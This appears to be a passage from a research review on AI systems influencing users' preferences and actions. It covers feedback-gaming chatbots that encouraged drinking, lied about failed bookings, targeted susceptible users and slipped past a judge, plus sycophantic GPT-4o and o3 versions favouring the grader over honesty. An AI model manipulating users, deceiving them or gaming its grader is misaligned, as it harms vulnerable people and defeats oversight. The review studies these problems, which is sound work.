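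Such an effect would be harder to detect. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't alter preferences. This is a sensible test for provocation, but it would miss the effect of the rule based on clicks. The system would show left-wing users left-wing posts in both worlds, so the test would find no tampering even if the real users were growing steadily more partisan. The DR-MDP's definition of an influence incentive would cover this case because it compares the system with doing nothing.

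### Chatbots rewarded by simulated users

Most of this work on recommenders is several years old, and researchers have since turned to chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. Each round trained the chatbot on the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

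| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as drink or gamble | To encourage it |
| Politics | Asks a question that hints at an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking fails and the user can't see the error | To say it worked, or to talk the user out of going |
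| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |

The chatbot learned these behaviors within a few rounds, and larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, the chatbot learned to please people who had more or less said what they wanted to hear. The booking setting combines deception with steering. In one example, the chatbot asked whether the user was sure about going to New York in such weather.

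The advice setting comes closest to rewarding a chatbot for prompting an action. A user might ask whether online bingo is a safe way to relax after work. The chatbot answers, and another model estimates how likely the user now is to play. The simulation then determines whether they do and adds the outcome to the conversation. Users who play have a good time, which can raise their rating of the chatbot's next answer. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by getting people to act, and it learned to do so.

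However, the researchers wrote the user's good time into the simulation, and they acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The user rates the chatbot more highly because bingo turned out to be fun, which isn't the kind of effect of acting that self-perception or dissonance theory would predict. Nothing in the setting requires the user to value gambling any more than before. Williams and colleagues call what their chatbots learned "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences or values. Their conversations had at most two exchanges, and no simulated user returned later with different tastes.

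To look for lasting change, an experiment would have to let simulated users carry their preferences from one conversation to the next, and reward the chatbot for later conversations too. Researchers could then train a second chatbot on simulated users whose preferences never changed. If only the first chatbot pressed users to act, it would have learned to do so because acting changed their preferences.

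Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, but training was unstable and the chatbots became no more harmful than those trained on one or two. They attributed this to the limits of their method. Longer horizons may still create stronger incentives, as the theory implies, but the 2024 method was not good enough to test this. Developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning, so the result is a poor guide to what current training would produce.

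### Targeting a few users

Because not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to drink, Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which as few as 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. They gave each user a profile, and the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users to drink and gave the others sensible advice.

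The chatbot could identify susceptible users without the description "gullible". In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to treat people who liked red as susceptible. When the opening messages and profiles contained no clue, it had to identify susceptible users during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

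A developer who tested such a chatbot on typical users would see very little wrong with it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly showed little or no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the differences from the original model disappeared.

The experiment is less convincing about how often this would happen in practice. Language models played the users, and they may reward flattery more consistently than people do. A real person who relapses after a chatbot's encouragement might come back and give it a thumbs-down. The researchers reply that a small minority who don't would be enough to cause the problem. That is a fair point, but if a real minority gave mixed ratings, it would also be harder for the model to learn to identify them during training.

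They tried two kinds of remedy. In the first, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the chatbot's harmful behaviour fell only slightly, while its scores on the standard tests improved. If a developer relies on those tests, this remedy may be worse than none.

In the second, another model, the judge, read the conversations and vetoed harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. The researchers tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Vetoes often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful habits from borderline ones that got through. In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, and it learned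 to discourage people from booking instead. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deception. The judge still let the discouragement through, presumably because a remark about the weather looks innocent on its own.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to filter out prompted acts. Unlike a lie about a ticket, which is false in any conversation, a suggestion to stay at home is often good advice.

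### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

Six months later, a version of the problem appeared in a commercial product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

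OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Before the release, the model had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The simulated chatbots had also passed standard tests, so it was not very surprising that OpenAI's tests missed the problem.

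The episode is good evidence that training on real users' ratings can produce flattery outside a laboratory, although OpenAI changed several things at once and could only judge afterwards which of them mattered. It is evidence only that the model learned to please users. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model received more reward by changing what they wanted. Even the model's urging people to act on impulse could have been learned without any benefit from what they did next, because a user who announces a rash plan can reward encouragement on the spot, without carrying the plan out. Whether a few days of flattery affected users is a separate question.

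### Following the grader

A model that pleases people may have learned that they like agreement, or it may have learned more generally to do whatever earns a high score. These are hard to tell apart because a model that follows its users' wishes behaves the same as one that follows the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader.

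One copy trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which stated that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The second copy trained on documents that stated the reverse. Both then wrote code. If f is one of the styles, R(grader: f) is how often the first copy used it, and R(users: f) is how often the second did, the measure is

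logit R(grader: f) − logit R(users: f),

where logit R means the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive result means that the model tended to side with the grader. The documents described only what each party preferred and never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

The documents had to state both parties' preferences, because when they mentioned only one party's, models tended to treat it as everyone's. A model that had really learned to serve users might then adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users wanted it too.

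The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly on average, although the trend was clearer in some tests than in others. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the measure changed comparatively little during training, so the later versions had not simply become more suggestible.

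In a more serious test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The individual rates are harder to interpret. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model more honest, probably because both contained a lot about honesty. In the late version, the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task left the rate close to what it was without any documents, as would be expected if the model already behaved as though finishing was what counted.

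A model with safety training might behave differently, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. They also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests for reward. The cheating version's behaviour shifted an average of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original. Learning one way to exploit a grader may make a model more responsive to graders in general.

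The experiment involved no users, and the grader described in the documents was software with fixed preferences about code. The experiment therefore found a very general form of learning to please a grader, but it could not have found a model that changes its grader's preferences. When people do the grading, a model could get higher ratings by giving them what they like or by changing what they like.

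The same method could test for this by training one copy of a chatbot on documents stating that people who act on a suggestion go on to enjoy similar advice for months, and another copy on documents stating that acting makes no difference to what people enjoy. The two sets of documents would have to match on how much people like receiving suggestions. If the first copy then pressed its users to act more often than the second did, it would be because it expected the acts to change them.

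## Assistants that lead users to act: experiments and records of real use

Simulated users do whatever their programmers decide, so only experiments with real people can show what happens after an assistant gets someone to act. In several large experiments reported in 2025 and 2026, assistants were good at getting people to sign petitions, give money and follow advice. There is much less evidence that people's attitudes then changed to match.

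### Signatures and opinions

In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked to a chatbot for about seven minutes. Some discussed a neutral subject, while the chatbot tried to get the others to sign a real petition, for example on electoral reform or pig welfare, without revealing this aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The persuasive conversations raised the proportion who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different strategies.

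People's support for the petitions also rose, by 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment. But the conversations that raised support most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few data points, either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

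Comparing the instructions directly gives more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, chatbots that focused on facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for chatbots with other instructions, yet both produced about the same number of extra signatures. In the second, giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective strategy for getting signatures. Some strategies had no detectable effect on support for the petition, but all of them raised signing by at least 16 points.

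One strategy used a foot-in-the-door technique within a single conversation. The chatbot led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge, so that signing would seem consistent with what they had already said. This raised signing by 20.6 points, but helping people plan when and how they would sign did just as well (21.2 points), and letting the chatbot mix all the strategies did slightly better (23.7 points). Commitment may therefore have contributed, but it was not needed to produce an increase of this size.

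The conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the petition, and changed opinions mainly among people who did not. This fits poorly with a simple account in which each prompted act moves a person a little towards the value it expresses. Someone who has opposed factory farming for years learns hardly anything about themselves by finally signing a petition about pigs. If assistants mostly prompt acts of this kind, they could collect many signatures without changing what anyone cares about.

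The experiments don't test the last step of that chain, because people rated their support again before they had the chance to sign. They show that an assistant can get people to act without first changing their minds, but signing might have changed some minds afterwards. To find out, researchers could offer the petition to a random half of the people the chatbot talked to and ask everyone for their opinion a month later.

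### A changed ranking without a changed rating

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, measured opinions after people had made a new choice. They asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, discuss them with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and rank them again. The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible orders to argue for, regardless of the participant's own ranking. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to facts about their lives, such as their job, income and values. It also matched its tone to the personality of half of the participants, chosen independently of the first half.

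Among people who heard arguments about their own circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Matching people's personality made no reliable difference. The personal arguments used the same facts about the companies. They did not detectably change any of seven ratings of the AI, including how trustworthy, intelligent and correct it seemed and whether people would use it again. But people who heard them noticed that the AI had influenced them more (5.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46). People who disagreed with the AI most at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had furthest to go, but they also judged its advice less correct.

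People rated how likely they were to invest in each company from 0 to 100, which is a better measure of whether their attitudes changed than their opinions of the AI. After the conversation, the AI's favourite company had gained 27.6 points on its least favourite with the personal arguments and 27.4 without them. The personal arguments therefore led more people to reorder the companies without further changing how much they wanted to invest in them.

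If making a new choice shifted people's evaluations to match, the group that changed its rankings more often should have shown a larger gain. But this is a rough test, because people gave the new ratings within minutes, had no money at stake, and may often have swapped two companies they considered almost equal.

Rahman and colleagues compare their result with two others. In Genç and colleagues' experiment on charitable giving, pessimistic chatbots made people feel worse and less attached to the cause, and people who felt worse then gave more, possibly to cheer themselves up. In experiments on flattering chatbots, by contrast, people preferred the AI that had swayed them. Rahman and colleagues suggest that an AI's influence can come with bad feelings, good feelings or hardly any visible reaction.

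In the charity experiment, the chatbots' personalities did not reliably change how much people gave. The only evidence is that sadder people gave more, which may be because generous people are easier to sadden. The experiment therefore does not establish that the chatbots led people to give more to a cause they had come to care about less.

### The next donation

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation of about ten minutes, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

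About four and a half months later, the researchers offered these people a new chance to donate and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. This comes close to a foot-in-the-door experiment with a long delay. If giving once had taught people that they were generous, more of those who had talked to the AI should have donated again.

The result is less decisive than it looks, because the AI created few new donors. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and much of the extra money came from people giving larger amounts. If each of those additional donors had really changed, and gave 30 pence more at the second opportunity than they otherwise would have, the average across everyone would have risen by 1.8 pence. The estimated difference between the AI and the canvassers at follow-up was 1.4 pence, with a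 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The experiment makes a large general change unlikely, but it could easily have missed a substantial change in a few people.

Changes in opinion also faded in the same paper's experiments on policy, where people only talked and did not have to do anything. The AI initially moved their views by 12.9 points out of 100, and 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. That is still a measurable effect from one conversation of about fourteen minutes, but an assistant would probably have to return to a subject many times to make a change in opinion last.

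### Chatbots that take the user's side

An assistant can also influence what people do by approving of what they have already done. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how this approval affects someone in a quarrel.

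In two of the experiments, people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
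|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattering replies with people who received critical ones, so part of the gap may have arisen because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Measuring how much of it came from flattery would require a group that received no advice. Neither the tone nor the label made a significant difference.

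In all three experiments, people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to use it again. Someone who has put off apologising to a friend may therefore go back to the same chatbot when the friend stops calling. Over time, this could create a loop in which acting on the advice leads to more of the same advice. However, the experiments measured only what people said they would do, not whether they apologised or used the AI again.

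It is also unclear whether people's own actions contributed to these effects. In the imagined quarrels, people read the reply, wrote a message to the other person, and then rated themselves. A person who has just written "I did nothing wrong" may feel committed to that position, or may have thought of new reasons for it. But people in both groups wrote messages, so the experiments can't separate the effect of writing from that of reading the reply. Asking a random half of the participants to rate themselves before writing would help.

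The chatbot's agreement with users could alone explain the results. An exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel, and that person's point of view, less often. Users who hear only their own side have less reason to apologise, whether or not they take any action. That would be an effect of exposure, much like the effect of a writing assistant's one-sided suggestions.

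### Messages that people sent and regretted

Experiments cannot easily show how often people hand personal decisions to an assistant in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They studied what they call situational disempowerment, in which people hold false beliefs, make judgements that don't reflect their own values (in Schwartz's sense), or act against those values.

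The researchers could rarely tell what someone's values were from a transcript, so they mostly measured the *potential* for such harm. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three problems. For actions, the rating was moderate if a user regularly asked the assistant what to do about significant but isolated decisions, and severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale the two could still have differed often.

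Severe cases of each kind occurred in one in ten thousand to one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. The most common pattern for actions was what the researchers call complete scripting, in which the assistant wrote ready-to-send messages, sometimes with instructions about when to send them. Users asked what to say, answered "perfect", and came back for the next message.

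The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret, and found signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 270. One group of about fifty users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, with remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

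These users disowned the messages they had sent, often in relationships that mattered a great deal to them. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people simply came to value what they had done. The reaction is consistent with self-perception theory, because the users could blame the assistant for what they had sent. Dissonance theory would probably have predicted that more of them would decide the message was justified.

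But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for regret, so they would have missed people who came to agree with what they had sent. Suppose an assistant writes a cold message to a user's sister, and over the next few months the user comes to believe that the sister deserved it. The transcript might end with "perfect, I'll send that". It would look the same if the message had matched what the user already felt, or if the user had never sent it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation and warn that some people may realise only years later that they acted against their own values. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in the main sample, but do not treat this as evidence that there were none.

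In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where people had acted against their values, partly because the researchers had used regret to identify those cases. A company that trained its models on such ratings could reinforce the scripting and hear about the consequences only from the few users who came back to complain.

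To learn whether sending scripted messages changes people's values, researchers would need to ask users about their values beforehand and again several months later, and compare them with a group that wrote its own messages. They would have to assign people to the two groups at random, because people who ask an assistant to handle a break-up may differ from those who don't.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants that compared what people wanted with what they sent. For some participants, the assistant replaced the cancellation letter they had asked for with a letter requesting a suspension, which fitted their earlier conversation better. Of these participants, 75.0% sent the suspension letter, including 11 who still gave cancellation as their final intention. A record of sent letters would count these 11 as choosing suspension. The others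 who sent it may have changed their minds, but they could have done so when they read the letter, before they sent it. When the assistant objected openly instead, fewer people sent anything, but the letters they did send matched the original instruction.

### Advice and exercise that people wanted

Many people ask an assistant to help them change. Their actions then follow from something they already value, and the question is whether the help lasts. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice.

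In the control group, who chatted with the chatbot about hobbies, 59.5% reported following its suggestions. Nobody checked whether participants had actually done what they reported. They were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice, and more than 60% reported following high-stakes advice. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the proportion who reported following its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

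Following the advice did not make people noticeably better off. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse right after the conversation, and by the follow-up their well-being was no different from that of people who talked about hobbies. The study didn't measure whether their values had changed. A man who chose to discuss his health and then took up morning walks may have come to care more about being fit, but he evidently already cared about it somewhat.

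Longer use does not necessarily help. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which people's mood improved by about 2.5 points more during conversations with chatbots that tried to build a relationship with them than with chatbots that avoided doing so. The benefit shrank with repeated conversations and did not lead to better psychological or social health.

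He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, used AI to show people an ideal version of themselves exercising, by putting their faces on videos of a fitter person. In a one-week study with 28 people, the videos improved performance, while motivational messages in a clone of the person's own voice had no significant effect. In a later four-week study with 31 people, those who watched the videos kept outperforming the control group, although they improved more slowly after two weeks.

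In interviews, people said they got used to the videos and paid less attention to them. He and colleagues also report that people adopted the person in the video as their own goal. Of all the results here, this comes closest to a prompted activity turning into something people value for themselves, but it comes from interviews with a few people who were still receiving the videos. Both groups were exercising, so the difference in their performance reflects what the videos added and can't show how exercising itself affected people's goals. If the researchers had stopped the videos after four weeks and returned three months later, they could have seen who was still exercising.

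## Proposed limits on changing users' values

The people who watched fitter versions of themselves had at least volunteered for a study about exercise. It is harder to judge an assistant that changes a user who never asked to be changed but is pleased afterwards. Suppose an assistant suggests a small act of charity to a user, Ruth, every evening. Each takes at most two minutes, such as giving a pound to a food bank or writing to a neighbour who has been ill. Ruth did not ask for the suggestions and finds them slightly annoying at first. A year later she gives more, notices more often when people need help, and is glad of the change.

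No experiment on prompted acts has found a change in values this large. But a rule about AI influence should lead to a sensible result if one happened, and the existing proposals lead to quite different results.

### Four ways to score Ruth's year

In a DR-MDP, Ruth can be in one of two conditions, original or generous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original Ruth scores each suggestion −1, the generous Ruth scores it +2, and both score an evening without one 0. If she changes after 180 days, the scores she gives at the time add up to −180 + 2 × 185 = 190 over a year, so a system that maximises real-time reward would send the suggestions. But a system with the same objective turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so this total is a weak defence of the assistant. Carroll and colleagues also compare four objectives that deal with influence in other ways.

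One of them judges each day by the person Ruth would have been by then without the assistant. The system maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ),

where P₀(θₜ = θ) is the probability that she would have been in condition θ at step t if the system had done nothing. The earlier penalty on preference shifts made a similar comparison, with random recommendations in place of inaction. If Ruth would have stayed as she was, every suggestion scores −1 and the assistant sends none. If she had a probability p of being generous by then anyway, perhaps because of a friend who volunteers, a suggestion scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive once p exceeds a third. The assistant would therefore encourage people who were fairly likely to become generous without it, and leave alone the people it could change most.

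Carroll and colleagues describe the general failure as giving up on helping people improve more than they would have on their own. The objective also doesn't reliably prevent bad influence. Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet if his assistant had done nothing, so an assistant with this objective would still push him into poetry.

A stricter objective forbids any departure from the path Ruth would have taken. It maximises real-time reward, Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), but only among policies π for which

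P_π(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁) = P₀(θ₀, …, θ_H₋₁).

This rule requires every sequence of conditions to be exactly as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing. Raising Ruth's chance of becoming generous from 10% to 11% would break the rule, even if she longed to change. Since θ also covers beliefs and moods, telling her that a food bank has opened on her street might break it too. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this objective is to do nothing.

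Designers could instead use a single reward function, θ*, and maximise Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ*). They might choose the preferences Ruth would have without her cognitive biases. A year of suggestions totals 730 by the generous Ruth's scores, so the assistant would start on the first evening, but −365 by the original Ruth's, so it would never start. Whoever picks θ* therefore settles the dispute, and even a good choice can go wrong. If θ* mostly scores how much money reaches the food bank, the assistant may get a higher total by making Ruth feel guilty every night. By the end of the year she would be giving a lot and hating it, much as Derek ended up hating poetry.

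The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence only if every version of the person accepts it. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that condition θ would expect from policy π over all the steps. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for the others. The original Ruth's total for the year is −365 with suggestions and 0 without them, so she can veto them. If she had been indifferent to them at the start, the totals with suggestions would have been 0 for the original Ruth and 730 for the generous one, and the rule would require the suggestions. If she had disliked them by even 0.01 per evening, the rule would forbid them. We can't infer whether Ruth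 minded the suggestions from the fact that she never asked for them.

| Objective | Ruth minds at first (−1) | Ruth is indifferent at first (0) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by who she would have been | No suggestions | Either |
| Forbid any departure | No suggestions | No suggestions |
| Privilege the generous Ruth | Suggestions | Suggestions |
| Require every version to accept | No suggestions | Suggestions |

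The table assumes that Ruth would not have changed without the assistant.

ParetoUD often permits only inaction. Inaction always passes the first test because it is no worse than itself, while any other policy has to satisfy every version of the person that *some* policy could produce, even if the chosen policy never would. If constant nagging could turn Ruth into someone who loathes charity, that version of Ruth can also veto a policy. A more persuasive system could produce more versions of a person and would therefore face more vetoes. In Bob's case, the sceptic loses 110 points each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, so any policy that ever shows him one fails. Inaction fails ParetoUD if another policy helps one version and harms none, so Kanwal and Tran slightly overstate the point when they say that inaction always satisfies it. When no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues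 suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

### Preferences about changing

The original Ruth's −1 reflects her dislike of the suggestions, but she might either see nothing wrong with how she is or wish she were a more generous person. Franklin and colleagues call such a wish a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have. For example, some people have racist instincts that they would like to be rid of.

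They treat people's preferences about *how* their preferences change as a separate matter. Ruth might want to become generous but object to becoming so through prompts whose purpose nobody had explained. They cite a philosophical account on which subliminal influence is objectionable because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the preferences they do. Ruth's case is less objectionable because she saw every suggestion, though she may not have connected the suggestions with the change in her values.

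Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model so that a reward function can also score a change from one condition to another. Suppose the original Ruth scores each suggestion −1 but would give +500 for becoming more generous. The year is then worth 135 to her (500 − 365). If the generous Ruth is also glad of the change, the rule that every version of her must accept it no longer blocks it. However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a man who vaguely wishes he liked opera would not want his phone to play only opera.

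One objection is that a system can also shift meta-preferences. The generous Ruth may have come to approve of being steered as well as of giving, and the +500 could itself be the result of an earlier month of prompts. Franklin and colleagues observe that people settle conflicts between their preferences inconsistently, depending on the circumstances and the framing. An assistant that asks "Would you like to be a kinder person?" will probably get more agreement than one that asks "May I try to change your values?" Appealing to what Ruth would want after calm, fully informed reflection doesn't avoid the problem, because trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, and some people feel that their truest preferences emerge in more emotional moments.

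The assistant could ask Ruth about her meta-preferences before it sends its first suggestion, when it hasn't yet had a chance to affect her answer. But other people and platforms will already have shaped that answer, and holding her to it forever would be another form of lock-in. I think the objection is only partly right. It shows that meta-preferences can't be the final authority, but they are still useful as evidence.

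The assistant's own records, like click records, would not show why Ruth's behaviour had changed. If she accepted 20% of its suggestions in the first month and 80% in the last, she may have changed, or the system may have learned what she likes. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The Problem of Behaviour and Preference Manipulation in AI Systems*, add a third explanation: the system may have taught her to behave in a way that raises its score. For instance, she may tap "done" because it is the quickest way to clear the screen.

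### Removing the reason to change her

Another approach tries to remove the system's incentive to change Ruth, so that designers don't have to decide whether she is right before or after the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first labels part of the world "delicate". A state is delicate if designers can't easily write a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The system then learns from the effects of its actions on reward, except those that pass through the delicate state.

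Suppose an assistant is considering an action that could affect Ruth's generosity. Ordinary training scores the action by the total reward expected if her generosity develops as it would after that action. The path-specific objective instead scores it by the total reward expected if her generosity develops as it would have after a default action, such as staying silent. To compute this, designers have to choose the default, predict how her generosity would develop under it, and use that prediction in place of the action's actual effect on her generosity.

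Suppose the assistant earns 1 point for each suggestion that Ruth accepts and loses 0.3 points for each interruption, whether or not she accepts. Ruth accepts 20% of suggestions before she becomes generous and 80% afterwards, so a suggestion is worth an average of −0.1 points before the change and 0.5 after it. If the assistant makes one suggestion every evening for a year, 180 before the change and 185 after it, ordinary training would credit the suggestions with −0.1 × 180 + 0.5 × 185 = 74.5 points. A path-specific objective scores every evening as if Ruth had not changed, so the total is −0.1 × 365 = −36.5 points and the assistant stays silent. If she later became generous because of a friend, the assistant could take her new values as its starting point and begin to make suggestions.

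Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the same flexibility with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points, while the path-specific agent goes the long way round for 1 point. But if the path-specific agent knocks the person in by accident, it takes the short path.

The method removes the assistant's incentive to change users' values, but their values can still change as a side effect. If the penalty for an interruption is 0.1 instead of 0.3, each suggestion earns the assistant an immediate net reward of 0.1. The assistant sends suggestions for that reason alone, and Ruth changes just as much. Farquhar and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested their objectives in the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues. The objectives slowed the drift in users'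 interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, though they admit that stability is hard to prove. The experiment on X fits this suggestion for party identification, but less well for opinions on particular issues. Designers also cannot measure path-specific effects over more than one step by experiment alone, so they need a simulation and further assumptions.

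Designers also need to mark everything that matters as delicate. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that removing an incentive to control one variable achieves little if another variable acts as a proxy for it. If designers protected Ruth's generosity but not her list of email subscriptions, the assistant would still gain from signing her up to a dozen charities, and their emails could then change how generous she is.

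### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and often good, and would rather govern it than remove it. They propose "constructive alignment", in which a system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being over a whole period, subject to five limits.

| Limit | What it requires | Ruth's year |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Short-term wants, goals, identity and values must not conflict too much | Passes, unless giving conflicts with something like saving for a home |
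| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened | Passes, because she is glad |
| Bounded influence | Preferences must not move too far from a baseline | Depends on the limits and the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind the person's preferences must not grow | Passes if the assistant describes the charities accurately |
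| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open | Passes if she can easily stop |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as the final objective in a DR-MDP, since a system can meet it by producing someone who approves. The limit on influence has to make up for that. If d is some measure of distance between preferences, π the assistant's policy and π₀ the baseline, Ruth's divergence on day t is

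Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

This must never exceed a maximum, δ, and its sum over all days must stay within a budget, B.

Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but they apply it to Δ(t), which measures how far Ruth has moved from the baseline by day t. Suppose generosity is scored from 0 to 100 and the assistant raises Ruth's score by 0.05 points a day. After a year, she is 18.25 points from the baseline. A limit on daily change, Δ(t) − Δ(t − 1), would probably allow this because she moves only 0.05 points each day. The limit as written is better suited to a long chain of small acts because it restricts their accumulated effect.

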